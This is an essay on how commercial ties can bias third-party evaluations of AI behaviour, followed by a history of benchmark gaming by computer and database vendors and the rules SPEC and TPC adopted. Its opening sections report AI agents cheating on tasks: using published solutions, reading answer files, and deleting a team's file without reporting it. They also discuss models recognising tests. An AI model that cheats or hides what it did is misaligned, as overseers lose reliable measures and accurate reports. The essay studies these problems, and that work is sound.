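# Commercial Incentives and Credibility in Third-Party AI Behavioral Evaluation

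## What is third-party behavioral evaluation, and why might its results not be believed?

In third-party behavioral evaluation, an organisation that neither built nor buys an AI model tests what the model tends to do, such as whether it lies, cheats or refuses requests. Developers cite the results when they release a model, and businesses and journalists use them to compare models. Some testers are charities or government bodies. Others are companies that depend on fees, product sales or investors' money, and the developers whose models they test are also their natural customers.

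Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, is one of these. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that includes a table ranking 20 models by how often they cheat. Each figure is the share of runs in which an agent (a model working alone on a task, with tools) cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Both companies also use Gray Swan's commercial platform, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's announcement of a $40 million funding round.

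None of this is evidence that the ranking is wrong. Gray Swan's home page shows Google DeepMind's logo under "Trusted by", so companies with some tie to the tester came both first and last. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control of the results. But a reader who wants to check the 0.8% figure has to rely mostly on Gray Swan's own account of how it got that number.

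### Behavior and capability

A behavioral evaluation measures what a model does when it could have done otherwise, while a capability test measures what it can do when it tries. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* describes an exercise in the summer of 2025 in which the two companies tested each other's models. OpenAI used the phrase "model propensities" for what behavioral evaluations measure. Anthropic's researchers wanted to learn how often, and in what circumstances, a model might attempt something harmful that nobody wanted.

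Testing what a model can do takes different evidence from testing what it tends to do. One success is enough to show that a model can pick a lock, but one lie shows very little about how honest a model is. A tendency is how often a model behaves a certain way over some range of situations, and somebody has to choose the range.

The same test runs can be used to score both capability and behavior. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and then audited the record of every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from a file in the test system. Without those passes, the success rate falls to 26.1%. A capability score may therefore be wrong if nobody has checked how the models behaved.

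### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, a developer tests its own model. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice as "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In second-party testing, a customer tests something it is buying, as when a bank tries out a chatbot before its staff use it. In third-party testing, the tester is neither the developer nor a customer, but may still have a stake in the results. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each was a third party and also a direct competitor.

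The labels can also be hard to apply to a single test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it is not always clear. According to Link, developers have built Gray Swan's benchmarks into their own pre-release checks. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, may therefore include a figure from a test that an outsider wrote and the developer ran. Readers who see the outsider's name could easily assume the whole evaluation was third-party work.

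Third-party evaluators differ in how they are funded. Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, use public funds. Nonprofit evaluators depend on grants and donations. Commercial evaluators need customers or investors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) notes that a conflict of interest can arise when an evaluator takes a developer's money or sells it services. Nonprofits can also have financial ties to developers. Based on figures in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave 38% of one nonprofit's 2025 revenue. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the hope of a job or of being invited back can also sway an evaluator.

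Commercial interest can push evaluators towards alarming results as well as flattering ones. Gray Swan, for example, sells tests to developers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, but it also sells protection to companies that deploy AI, and it benefits when those companies are worried. Its home page carries the line "Your AI Systems Will Misbehave". These incentives may partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly, or equally for every model.

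### From a scenario to a score

Faisal described an episode from Gray Swan's cheating test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several software teams reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report. Turning episodes like this into a percentage takes six steps, and each requires someone to make a choice.

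An evaluator first designs the scenario, which includes the task, the tools and the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, said this involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Details that look minor can change the result substantially. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents a new problem with an empty record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An evaluator who knows which situations lead a client's model to misbehave could leave them out, or never get round to building them, and every scenario in the finished set would still look reasonable.

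The evaluator must next choose the prompts, the written instructions that the model receives, and decide whether they should tell the model not to cheat. In the Dreadnode study, Kouremetis found that cheating fell from 33.0% with plain instructions to 8.5% with the strictest ones, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure. But in four models, an anti-cheating prompt made cheating more common. If models respond to the same wording in opposite ways, the wording can change their ranking as well as the overall rate of cheating. A client might well suggest its own wording, plausibly arguing that real customers would write that way. An evaluator who agrees gives the client considerable control over the results.

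A model may behave differently each time it gets the same prompt, so evaluators repeat their runs. Faisal reported that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which can easily miss a rare behavior. A model that cheats in one run out of ten has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not cheating in any of five independent runs. Pooling scenarios helps estimate the average rate, but it takes roughly 300 runs without cheating to show with 95% confidence that a model cheats less than 1% of the time. Runs cost money, so their number is partly a business decision. The evaluator also chooses the model version, its reasoning limit and its tools, and decides which runs failed for technical reasons and should be repeated. Few people will notice if the evaluator repeats runs with embarrassing results slightly more often than the rest.

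Grading decides whether the agent in the build cache cheated or was merely careless. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Under that definition, the grade depends a good deal on whether anyone told the agent to leave other teams' files alone. The institute used a second AI model to read the records, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, and also warned that its tool could have missed some.

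Money can bias an evaluation by affecting which mistakes get attention. Suppose a client is allowed to see and dispute the runs that the evaluator marked as cheating. The client will find the runs that were wrongly marked, but nobody will look for cheating that the evaluator missed. The reported cheating rate will then drift down even if everyone is honest.

Aggregation turns many graded runs into one number. If model A cheats in 20% of runs in each of 25 scenarios, while model B cheats in every run of four scenarios and never in the other 21, their average cheating rates are 20% and 16%, so B ranks higher. A ranks higher if the two are compared by their worst scenario, where A cheats in 20% of runs and B in 100%. Neither method is dishonest, but an evaluator would be better off not having to choose between them after seeing the results and knowing which developer is a customer, because it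 could pick the method that favors the customer.

The last decisions are which models to name, which result to put in the headline, when to publish, and whether to publish at all. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time for problems to be fixed before they publish. This is ordinary good practice for a security hole, but it is more problematic for a cheating rate, because by the time the figure appears the developer may have trained the model not to cheat in the exact situations tested. The developer can then announce that it has dealt with the problem, whether or not the model's wider tendency to cheat has changed.

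### Why outsiders cannot easily check

A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Car repair is a standard example, because the owner gets back a working car but does not know whether it needed the new part. Dave and colleagues apply the idea to AI scores, which stand in for qualities that consumers cannot assess directly.

The idea fits behavioral scores especially well. When an agent cheats successfully, its work looks just like a finished task, so a company can use a dishonest agent for months and be pleased with it. Even if the company catches the agent cheating, it can't tell from that one case whether the evaluator was wrong. A published cheating rate of 4% may have been too low, or it may have been right and the company saw one of the expected cases.

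Repeating the test is not much easier. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is sensible but prevents readers from rerunning them. Some evidence about a model may also be unavailable to the public. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the evidence bearing on its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows this material to outside evaluators, who report their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators' judgment of evidence it will never see.

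Reputation can keep evaluators honest only if somebody finds out when they are not. Even people inside the industry have had trouble telling good evaluators from bad ones. At the workshop that Stanford HAI described, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the lack of clear frameworks for which evaluators to trust, and in what areas. Without such a framework, a client list can be taken as proof of quality. In Link's announcement, an investor praised Gray Swan as one of only a handful of security vendors with leading AI developers as customers. Those customer relationships also give a skeptic reason to doubt the ranking.

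### Three ways to get a misleading number

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its ordinary work, but an evaluator reports 2%. The developer may have gamed the test, for example by training the model on the scenarios or on close copies of them. The evaluator's measurement is then correct, because the model does cheat in 2% of test runs, but it doesn't show how often the model cheats elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can have the same effect, and a model may develop it without anyone intending to game the test.

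Alternatively, the evaluator may have biased the result. In this case, the model again cheated in 10% of the test runs, but lenient grading lowered the figure to 2%. The evaluator could have done this without meaning to deceive anyone, by deciding every doubtful case in the model's favor.

Even if every number is accurate, someone may have published selectively. Suppose the evaluator ran five equally large sets of scenarios, and the model cheated in 2% of runs on one set and 12% on each of the other four, but only the 2% figure was published. An evaluator can cause this by withholding a client's bad results, or a developer can commission several outside tests and quote only the most favorable one in its system card.

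People arguing about a suspicious score often conflate these failings, although evidence of one is not evidence of another. Keeping test items secret makes gaming harder, but it does not prevent lenient grading, which it also makes harder for outsiders to spot. An evaluator with no financial ties to anyone can still be fooled by a developer who trained on the test. Even careful checking of published results will not reveal unpublished ones.

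Computer makers have run into all three failings since the 1980s, when companies that sold machines were also involved in the tests that ranked them. There is a long public record of what they did and the rules they then agreed on. Speed is much easier to measure than honesty, so a trick that worked on a speed test may well be even easier to use on a behavioral one.

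## How did computer makers game benchmarks before there were common rules?

Buyers in the early 1980s often compared computers by a single speed figure, which usually came from the manufacturer. Many manufacturers quoted MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. But some instructions do much more than others, and Dixit, in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, likens comparing them across different designs to comparing Latin and Greek. Suppose machine A can add two numbers in memory with one instruction, while machine B needs four simpler ones to fetch both numbers, add them and store the result. If A runs one million instructions a second and B runs four million, they do the same amount of work, but B's MIPS rating is four times as high. B's manufacturer can therefore make its machine look faster without cheating, by choosing MIPS as its headline figure.

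The synthetic benchmarks Whetstone and Dhrystone were attempts to do better. They are short programs that imitate the mix of operations in real software without doing any useful work. H. J. Curnow and B. A. Wichmann wrote Whetstone in 1976 to measure floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractional parts. Reinhold Weicker wrote Dhrystone in 1984 to measure work with whole numbers, and it also spends much of its time handling text. Dhrystones per second are a fairer measure than MIPS because every machine runs the same program, however many instructions it needs.

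A compiler, the software that translates a program into a machine's instructions, can inflate a benchmark score by deleting the work being timed. It may change a program in any way that leaves the output the same, and one standard technique, dead-code elimination, deletes calculations whose results the program never uses. If a benchmark takes a square root a million times and never prints it, a good compiler can delete the whole loop, and the machine then seems to take a million square roots in no time. Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark*, recalled that compilers did this to tiny benchmarks in the early 1980s, and that the same technique later ruined Dhrystone 1.1 as a test. Customers gained much less from dead-code elimination, since a payroll program uses nearly everything it calculates.

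Both programs were also small enough to fit in a cache, the fast memory close to the processor, so slow main memory did not lower a machine's score. As Dixit notes, nobody controlled the source code. Two companies could therefore quote Dhrystone figures from different versions of the program.

### Where tuning becomes cheating

John Mashey wrote a chip maker's performance reports in the late 1980s and then helped found SPEC, a consortium that began publishing common speed tests in 1989. He sorted the ways of raising a benchmark score into seven grades, from ordinary use to dishonesty.

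| What the tester or manufacturer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs the benchmark with simple, standard settings | Turning on the compiler's ordinary optimisation option, as many users do |
| Studies the benchmark closely and chooses the best settings | Finding the slowest parts of the code and rewriting them, if the benchmark allows it |
| Uses the benchmark to improve the compiler | Fixing a weakness that also slows down other programs |
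| Adds a special compiler option | An option that helps some programs and slows others, so users must turn it on themselves |
| Adds an optimisation that is of little use outside the benchmark | A faster way to copy the particular piece of text that Dhrystone copies |
| Makes the compiler recognise the benchmark | A compiler that searched for the name "DONGARRA", took the program to be Jack Dongarra's Linpack benchmark, and produced perfect code for it |
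| Lets the compiler produce incorrect code that the benchmark fails to expose | Code that ran Dhrystone quickly but crashed if someone moved the text to another permitted place in memory |

Dhrystone spends much of its time copying one string of 30 characters. A compiler for Intel's i860 chip padded the string to 32 characters, aligned it in memory, and copied it with four instructions. The output was correct, and the Dhrystone score was 30–40% higher than expected. But real programs copy strings of many lengths, and the trick usually fails when the compiler cannot see the string in advance. The industry calls this kind of feature a "benchmark special", meaning one that exists mainly to raise a benchmark score and brings no matching benefit in real use.

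It can be hard to tell a benchmark special from good engineering. Mashey objected to an optimisation for eqntott, a circuit-design program in SPEC's tests, because it targeted a few lines of code to raise a machine's overall integer score by 20%. Cliff Click replied that the technique, which handles several small values at once, is exactly right for jobs such as filtering a large image. Mashey did not object to a general version, and the two agreed that in practice compilers applied the technique only to code very close to eqntott's.

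I think Mashey's distinction is right, but a buyer can't apply it by looking at the score, because a general optimisation and a narrow one can produce the same eqntott result. To tell them apart, someone has to time other programs or read the compiler's output. According to Mashey, some manufacturers knew of such tricks and refused to use them, while others used every trick they had. A manufacturer that refused would get a lower score for an equally good machine, and few buyers would know why.

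### The DeWitt clause

Testing by outsiders might have exposed such tricks, but database vendors largely stopped it. In *Benchmarking Database Systems*, Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill (1983) of the University of Wisconsin compared several database systems by name. They built an artificial database whose contents they knew exactly, ran the same queries on each system and measured the elapsed time. Commercial INGRES took 38.4 seconds to pick 100 records out of 10,000 without an index, and Oracle took 194.2. DeWitt later recounted in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that a query matching records from two tables, again without an index, took INGRES about two minutes and Oracle more than five hours.

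The test was limited to one release of each product and one user at a time. Oracle also ran with less working memory than the researchers had intended, because it was unreliable with more, although they argued that this made little difference to such simple queries. In the test's favor, the paper also openly described the failings of DIRECT, one of the slow systems, which Wisconsin researchers had built themselves.

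Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, was angry about the results. Dyck's *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002) quotes David DeWitt as saying that Ellison called DeWitt's department head and told him, "You have to fire this guy". In an earlier account, DeWitt mentioned only an unnamed chief executive who complained repeatedly of unfair treatment, so the claim that Ellison wanted DeWitt fired rests on a recollection from nearly twenty years later.

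Oracle's licence forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its consent. DeWitt and Levine write in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* that the Wisconsin test led every database vendor except IBM to add such a ban. People in the industry call it the DeWitt clause. It lets a vendor approve good results for publication and block bad ones.

Vendors reasonably worry that a careless or hostile tester will set up their product badly. IBM addressed this without a veto over publication. Its licence, quoted in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*, let customers publish results if they disclosed their complete method, used current updates and followed IBM's tuning advice.

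Nobody can count the studies that the clause prevented, but some of its effects are visible. According to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), it is why research papers compare anonymous systems with names like "DBMS-X". *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* argues that many researchers never start benchmark studies because they know they couldn't publish them. The clause also remained in use long after the 1980s. Databricks dropped its own only in 2021, and Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests.

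Anonymous results are better than none, but they put much less pressure on vendors. DeWitt thought the Wisconsin test became popular mainly because it named real products. Vendors had to fix the weaknesses it exposed, and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. His group's later benchmarks for several simultaneous users each covered only one system, partly to avoid another fight, and vendors ignored them. DeWitt later thought this caution was a mistake.

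### DebitCredit without its requirements

Because outsiders could not publish freely, buyers of database systems had to rely heavily on vendors' own figures. In the mid-1980s, many of these came from TP1, a test that began inside IBM and simulated cash machine transactions. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, identifies two major flaws in TP1. It left out the network and the people at the terminals, which inflated the results, and it was poorly defined and unsupervised.

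Jim Gray, a database researcher at the computer maker Tandem, proposed a stricter test called DebitCredit in the trade magazine *Datamation* on 1 April 1985. About two dozen people contributed, many of them vendor employees, and Gray protected them by signing the article "Anon et al." The full version, *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (Anon Et Al, 1985), took its workload from a bank that had wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online in 1973. Gray and Levine (2005) identify the bank as Bank of America in *Thousands of DebitCredit Transactions-Per-Second*. Each transaction updates a customer's account, the teller's record and the branch's record, and adds a line to a history file. The score is the number of transactions per second, or tps.

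Gray attached four requirements to the score:

- Vendors had to publish the total cost of the system over five years, including maintenance. Otherwise a vendor could buy a high score with extra hardware and quote only part of the price.
- The specification described what the system had to do and left the choice of hardware and software open, so that any company could take part.
- The database had to grow with the claimed speed. A claim of 100 tps required 10 million accounts, and a claim of 1,000 tps required 100 million.
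- The system had to complete 95% of transactions in less than a second, so a vendor could not raise its tps by making customers wait.

Dropping one of these could greatly change the result. At 100 bytes each, 10 million accounts fill a gigabyte. Computers at the time typically had 2 to 4 megabytes of memory, so they had to fetch most accounts from disk. If a vendor cut the file to 10,000 accounts, it would fill only one megabyte and fit in memory. The machine would do much less work per transaction, and the vendor could still advertise the result as DebitCredit.

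Shanley writes that between 1985 and 1988 vendors often deleted key requirements to improve their results, and published extraordinary claims based on TP1, DebitCredit or their own interpretations of them. He doesn't say which vendors dropped which requirements. His account also comes from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a consortium that eight companies formed in 1988 to fix these problems, which had some interest in making the earlier years look bad. But DeWitt and Levine also call the period a "wild west".

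According to DeWitt, most vendors also ignored two tests that Gray's paper had defined, one for sorting a million records and the other for reading and updating every record in a file. They ran only DebitCredit, whose tps rating gave their marketing departments a single number to advertise.

Customers had trouble matching even the results in Gray's own paper. They typically reported three to five times the cost and a small fraction of the speed. The paper attributed this to vendors tuning their systems perfectly, while customers were busy getting theirs to work at all. If so, the vendors' figures were honest but still a poor guide to what a buyer would get.

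The competition brought improvements. DeWitt and Levine cite stored procedures, which let a database handle a whole transaction after one exchange of messages instead of four. But they also found that vendors concentrated on this simple transaction and its successors for about ten years, and mostly neglected the complex queries that businesses use for analysis.

### matrix300 and the common suite

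SPEC's first suite, released in October 1989, gave manufacturers the same ten programs to run. A machine's score on each program was the time a VAX 11/780 computer took divided by the time the machine took. The overall score, SPECmark89, was the geometric mean of the ten scores (the tenth root of their product).

One of the programs, matrix300, did calculations on large matrices, or tables of numbers. SPEC had included it to test the memory system, because the processor kept having to fetch data from main memory. New compilers divided the matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, and did as much as possible with each block before fetching the next. *SPEC Benchmarks*, a set of textbook pages, explains that this almost eliminated the trips to main memory, so matrix300 hardly tested memory any more. The pages compare two compilers on an IBM Powerstation 550. The newer one scored higher on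 matrix300 and on a similar program, nasa7, with special settings that the testers used only for those two programs.

A large gain on one program can noticeably raise the average. If one of the ten programs runs eight times faster and the other nine stay the same, the product of the ratios grows eightfold and its tenth root rises by 23% (8^(1/10) ≈ 1.23), whatever the original ratios were. An ordinary average can rise even more. If all ten ratios started at 20, it would rise to 34, a 70% increase. SPEC also published a separate score for the six floating-point programs, and the same speed-up in one of them would raise that score by 41% (8^(1/6) ≈ 1.41).

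SPEC dropped matrix300 when it made its 1992 suite. Dixit's tables give scores for several machines under both that suite and the previous one, and the two suites used the same VAX as their reference.

| Machine | Floating-point score, 1989 suite | Floating-point score, 1992 suite | Change | Change in integer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 6000/560 | 143.6 | 85.5 | −40% | −4% |
| HP 750 | 116.1 | 75.0 | −35% | −14% |
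| Silicon Graphics Crimson | 77.8 | 61.5 | −21% | −4% |
| Sun SPARCstation 2 | 27.4 | 22.7 | −17% | 0% |
| DECstation 5000/240 | 35.8 | 29.9 | −16% | −2% |

Matrix300 can't account for all of these falls, because the new floating-point suite had 14 programs instead of six and differed in other ways. But the falls were very uneven. The IBM machine's lead over the Silicon Graphics one shrank from 85% to 39%, although neither machine's processor or caches had changed.

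Mashey did not consider the episode cheating. The new technique was a real advance in compilers and could speed up other programs that work through large matrices. Dixit, who worked for IBM, also rejected the view that gains from software are cheating. The special settings are harder to defend, but the average would have misled many buyers even without them. A company that used its machine for accounting would have seen little or none of the matrix300 gain that had raised the machine's SPECmark.

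Even with a common suite, manufacturers could still game the results by concentrating on whichever program would raise the average most, and SPEC had to replace the suite in January 1992, little more than two years after its release.

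## What rules did the benchmark consortia adopt, and what did each rule fix?

The TPC and SPEC were both founded in 1988. In both, the companies that sold the machines also wrote the rules, ran the tests and judged each other's results. The TPC adopted several of its main rules only after vendors had exposed a gap in the existing ones, so the purpose of each rule is fairly clear.

### A public report with every result

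Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, had lost patience with vendors' claims based on TP1 and DebitCredit, and his campaign led to the founding of the TPC on 10 August 1988. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, followed in November 1989 and kept most of DebitCredit. According to Shanley, the council relaxed the response-time limit from 95% of transactions in under one second to 90% in under two. It also reduced the number of terminals that vendors had to simulate, to ten for every transaction per second they claimed, but made them include the terminals in the price. Vendors now also had to pass tests of whether the database kept its records intact, which made it harder to report a peak speed that a working system could not sustain.

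TPC-A also introduced the full disclosure report, a public document that had to accompany each result. The standard for TPC-C, a later benchmark that imitates a company taking and delivering orders, specifies the report's contents. The TPC (2010) wants a customer with the right products to be able to replicate the result, so the vendor must publish its program code and every setting it changed from the default. The vendor must also provide diagrams of the tested and priced systems, describe how they differ, and report the average, longest and 90th-percentile response times for each type of transaction. The sections follow a fixed order so that readers can easily compare reports.

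Much of this disclosure is meant to prevent tricks that vendors used in the 1980s. A vendor that tested one machine but quoted the price of a smaller one would have to disclose both, and a vendor that turned on an obscure option would have to list it. But disclosure on this scale works only when the test is public, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

### Letting rivals object

Companies published the first results in July 1990, and rival vendors began to complain immediately. A company could spot a rule violation in a competitor's report, but the TPC had no procedure for judging the complaint. During 1990 and 1991 the council gave the job of judging complaints to its Technical Advisory Board, which until then had only advised.

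Under the TPC's current rules (2024), a member that objects to a result sends its complaint to the board's chair and to the company that ran the test, which has seven days to answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy the challenger, the board hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the full council votes on it. A company can't avoid review by withdrawing its result after a rival has noticed the problem.

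The council removes a result if the violations together changed the speed or the price per transaction by more than 2%. Below that, the result normally stays on the list, but the vendor must add a note explaining the deviation and estimating its effect. The council removes results for some breaches whatever their size, including a benchmark special, a failed audit, a system that customers cannot order, or a third violation of the same rule within two years.

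If nobody objects during the review period, the TPC accepts the result automatically. After that it can revoke the result only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with price or availability. The TPC reasons that results soon lose their relevance and that it should spend its limited resources on current ones. This is sensible, but it makes acceptance hard to interpret, because several rivals may have checked an unchallenged result carefully, or none may have.

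### Advertising that went beyond the results

By the spring of 1991 dozens of companies had TPC results, and several were basing aggressive advertising campaigns on them. An advertisement could claim far more than an accurate result supported, a practice that people in the industry came to call benchmarketing. In June 1991 the council adopted its Fair Use policies, which called for "fidelity, candor, and due diligence" in any publicity that used TPC results.

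Those words are open to argument, and the current rules are more specific. A knowledgeable non-expert must be able to verify a claim from public information, which rules out estimates. In the TPC's example, a company that announces an estimate of 40,000 orders per minute and later measures 41,000 has still broken the rules, though less seriously than one that later measures 35,000. Anyone citing a TPC-C result must also give the price per order per minute and the date the system will be available. A company therefore can't advertise a machine's speed and leave out that it costs ten times as much as its rivals.

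The fines are small compared with the cost of testing. A major violation usually brings a fine of $500 to $2,000, or up to $10,000 if the company has committed another in the previous four years. According to Shanley, companies spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars running the tests. The council can also publicise the violation or start to expel the company, and bad publicity probably worries an advertiser more than the fine. In January 2021 the TPC publicly accused Nvidia of violating the policy, which Nvidia denied, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021).

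Shanley thought the policy had largely stopped companies from claiming TPC results they did not have. He conceded that in 1998 journalists, market researchers and users still felt the TPC had not done enough about benchmarketing.

### Oracle's discrete transactions

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A results. Standish argued that the option was a benchmark special because a typical customer would not use it, and that it had "violated the spirit of the TPC". Oracle replied that it had followed the specification to the letter, and it thought the accusation unfair because the specification mentioned neither benchmark specials nor the spirit of the TPC.

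Shanley grants that Oracle had some justification. The TPC required vendors to use commercially available software, but this did not stop a vendor from hiding a special component in an ordinary product and using it only for the test. Rivals had been able to read each other's disclosure reports for almost three years, but without a rule against benchmark specials they had no clear grounds for a challenge.

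In September 1993 the council passed Clause 0.2. It bans anything whose main purpose is to improve benchmark results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". The version in the TPC-C standard adds a set of questions for judging a suspicious feature:

- Is it generally available, documented and supported?
- Do restrictions limit its use outside the benchmark?
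- Is it poorly integrated into the rest of the product?
- Does it exploit something peculiar to the benchmark, such as the small range of transactions?
- Does the vendor discourage customers from using it, or fail to promote it?
- Does it take uncommon expertise to use?
- Is the pricing unusual?
- Do customers in that market use it, or is there evidence that a significant number will?

A feature can be a benchmark special without failing every question, and the council needs only a clear preponderance of evidence. The questions help when a narrow optimisation and a general one could produce the same score, as in Mashey's dispute over eqntott. Most of them can be answered by checking the manual and the price list and asking customers, and these sources are more likely than the score to distinguish a special from a useful feature.

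Clause 0.2 took effect for TPC-A in June 1994. Oracle decided not to test its discrete transactions option against the new rule, and withdrew all its results by October. The TPC never ruled on whether the option was a benchmark special. The withdrawal suggests that Oracle expected to lose, but the company may simply have wanted to avoid more bad press after a May 1993 headline in *Network World* called its results misleading.

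### Checking results before publication

The controversy also showed that the council could strike out a result and fine the vendor only after the vendor had advertised the result and harmed its competitors. In September and December 1993 the TPC therefore created a group of certified auditors, who had to approve every test and result before the vendor could submit or publicise it. Would-be auditors now go through an application, an exam, an interview and an apprenticeship.

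Vendors still ran the tests themselves. Shanley (1996), in *Why You Should Look at TPC-C First*, asked a panel of TPC members whether this compromised objectivity. Ed Whalen of Compaq said it did not, because companies knew competitors would read their disclosure reports closely. David Simons of Santa Cruz Operation added that the audit forced companies to control their tests much more carefully. Everyone on the panel worked for a vendor and so had an interest in defending the system. Still, the two safeguards complement each other, because an auditor can stop a bad result before it does harm and rivals have a strong motive to find what the auditor missed.

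Shanley later wrote that the auditors had been very effective at keeping out bad results, but he gave no figures for how many they had rejected.

### How much of the improvement was real

The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second (tps), at a cost of $25,500 for each tps. The highest ever was 3,692 tps at $4,873. Shanley admits that the performance of real systems did not grow by anything like this factor of 112, and gives four reasons for the rise:

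- Companies ran the earliest tests mainly for bragging rights, on systems that they had barely optimised.
- Hardware and software really did get faster.
- Vendors fixed faults in their products that the benchmark had exposed.
- Vendors became better at "playing the benchmarking game", partly by learning from each other how to run the test.

Disclosure may well have encouraged the gamesmanship. The current rules let any company copy the code and tuning methods in a rival's report, as long as it uses them only for TPC tests. A vendor that finds a trick therefore loses its advantage quickly, but the trick spreads, and everyone's scores can move further from the performance a customer would get.

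Multiplying each system's speed by its cost per tps gives a price of about $840,000 for the first system and $18 million for the record holder. The record holder was 112 times as fast but also 21 times as expensive, so it delivered only about five times as much speed per dollar. Part of that gain was also gamesmanship. Readers can make this comparison only because the TPC had adopted Gray's requirement to publish the full cost.

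First results can be a particularly poor baseline. The first TPC-C result, in September 1992, was 54 orders per minute, at a cost of $188,562 for each order per minute. By January 1998 the top result was 52,871 orders per minute, and the cost had fallen almost 1,400-fold to $135. Shanley again attributes the change to both real progress and greater knowledge of how to run the benchmark, and warns that comparing peak results exaggerates the improvement.

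### How SPEC replaced the toy programs

SPEC's founders had to start with the test programs. The group began with four companies, Hewlett-Packard, Sun, Apollo and MIPS, and sponsorship from a trade newspaper. SPEC's anniversary history quotes Mashey as saying that performance engineers were "so sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks".

Henning (2022), an Oracle engineer and the secretary of SPEC's CPU committee, gives an example of the problems the consortia faced in *A Retrospective Look at SPEC Benchmarking*. In 1985, one vendor produced a 164-page performance guide in which two test programs had a running time of zero, because the compiler had removed their calculations as dead code. The vendor had also altered several standard benchmarks, and it is unclear exactly how, so even an honest reader at another company could not have produced comparable figures.

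SPEC chose real applications, such as the compiler gcc, and required everyone to run the same source code on the same data. Its benchmarks also check the output, because it is easy to make a program fast if its results don't have to be correct. This check addresses the worst practice on Mashey's list, a compiler that produces incorrect code. A compiler could determine everything that some programs in the 1989 suite would do, so later suites relied more on programs that read external data.

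Dhrystone already had run rules, as Henning points out, but nobody enforced them. SPEC's members review one another's compliance. SPEC (2024) requires an optimisation to speed up "a larger class of workloads" than the benchmark suite itself. The vendor must also document, support and encourage the configuration it tested, and customers must be able to buy it. The parts generally have to be on sale within three months of publication, so a company can't win with a machine it never ships.

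SPEC's processor benchmarks also separate a baseline score from a tuned "peak" score. For the baseline, testers must use the same compiler settings for all programs written in the same language, while for the peak score they may choose different settings for each program. If this rule had applied to matrix300, the special settings that testers used for only two programs could have raised the peak score but not the baseline. Buyers can also compare the two scores to see how much of a machine's speed depends on tuning that ordinary users may never do.

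Reviews usually last two weeks. The committee's chair assigns at least one member to read each result closely, preferably one that didn't supply technology affecting the result, and all the other members may review it too. If the committee later finds that a published result broke the rules, SPEC replaces the scores with "NC", for non-compliant, states the reason, and keeps the page on its website. This is more useful than deleting the result, because readers can see which companies have broken the rules and how.

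Some SPEC benchmarks allow companies to publish results without a review. Any member may then demand a full disclosure. The company must supply it within ten working days, and it becomes public. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a score of 1,000 and turns out to have used 50 chips. A rival that scored 999 with 25 chips may say so in its advertising.

Suites also become less useful as vendors tune for them, and matrix300 showed how quickly that can happen. SPEC now announces a retirement in advance and usually stops accepting results six months later. During a transition period, it can also require anyone who submits a result from the old suite to submit one from the new suite. But SPEC has to finish the replacement first. It released new processor suites in 1992, 1995, 1999, 2006 and 2017. Henning blames the last, 11-year gap partly on arguments over how to handle parallel processing,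 how long programs should run and how much memory they should need. Meanwhile, vendors could keep tuning for the same programs, and SPEC published more than 48,000 results from the 2006 suite.

### Who pays and who votes

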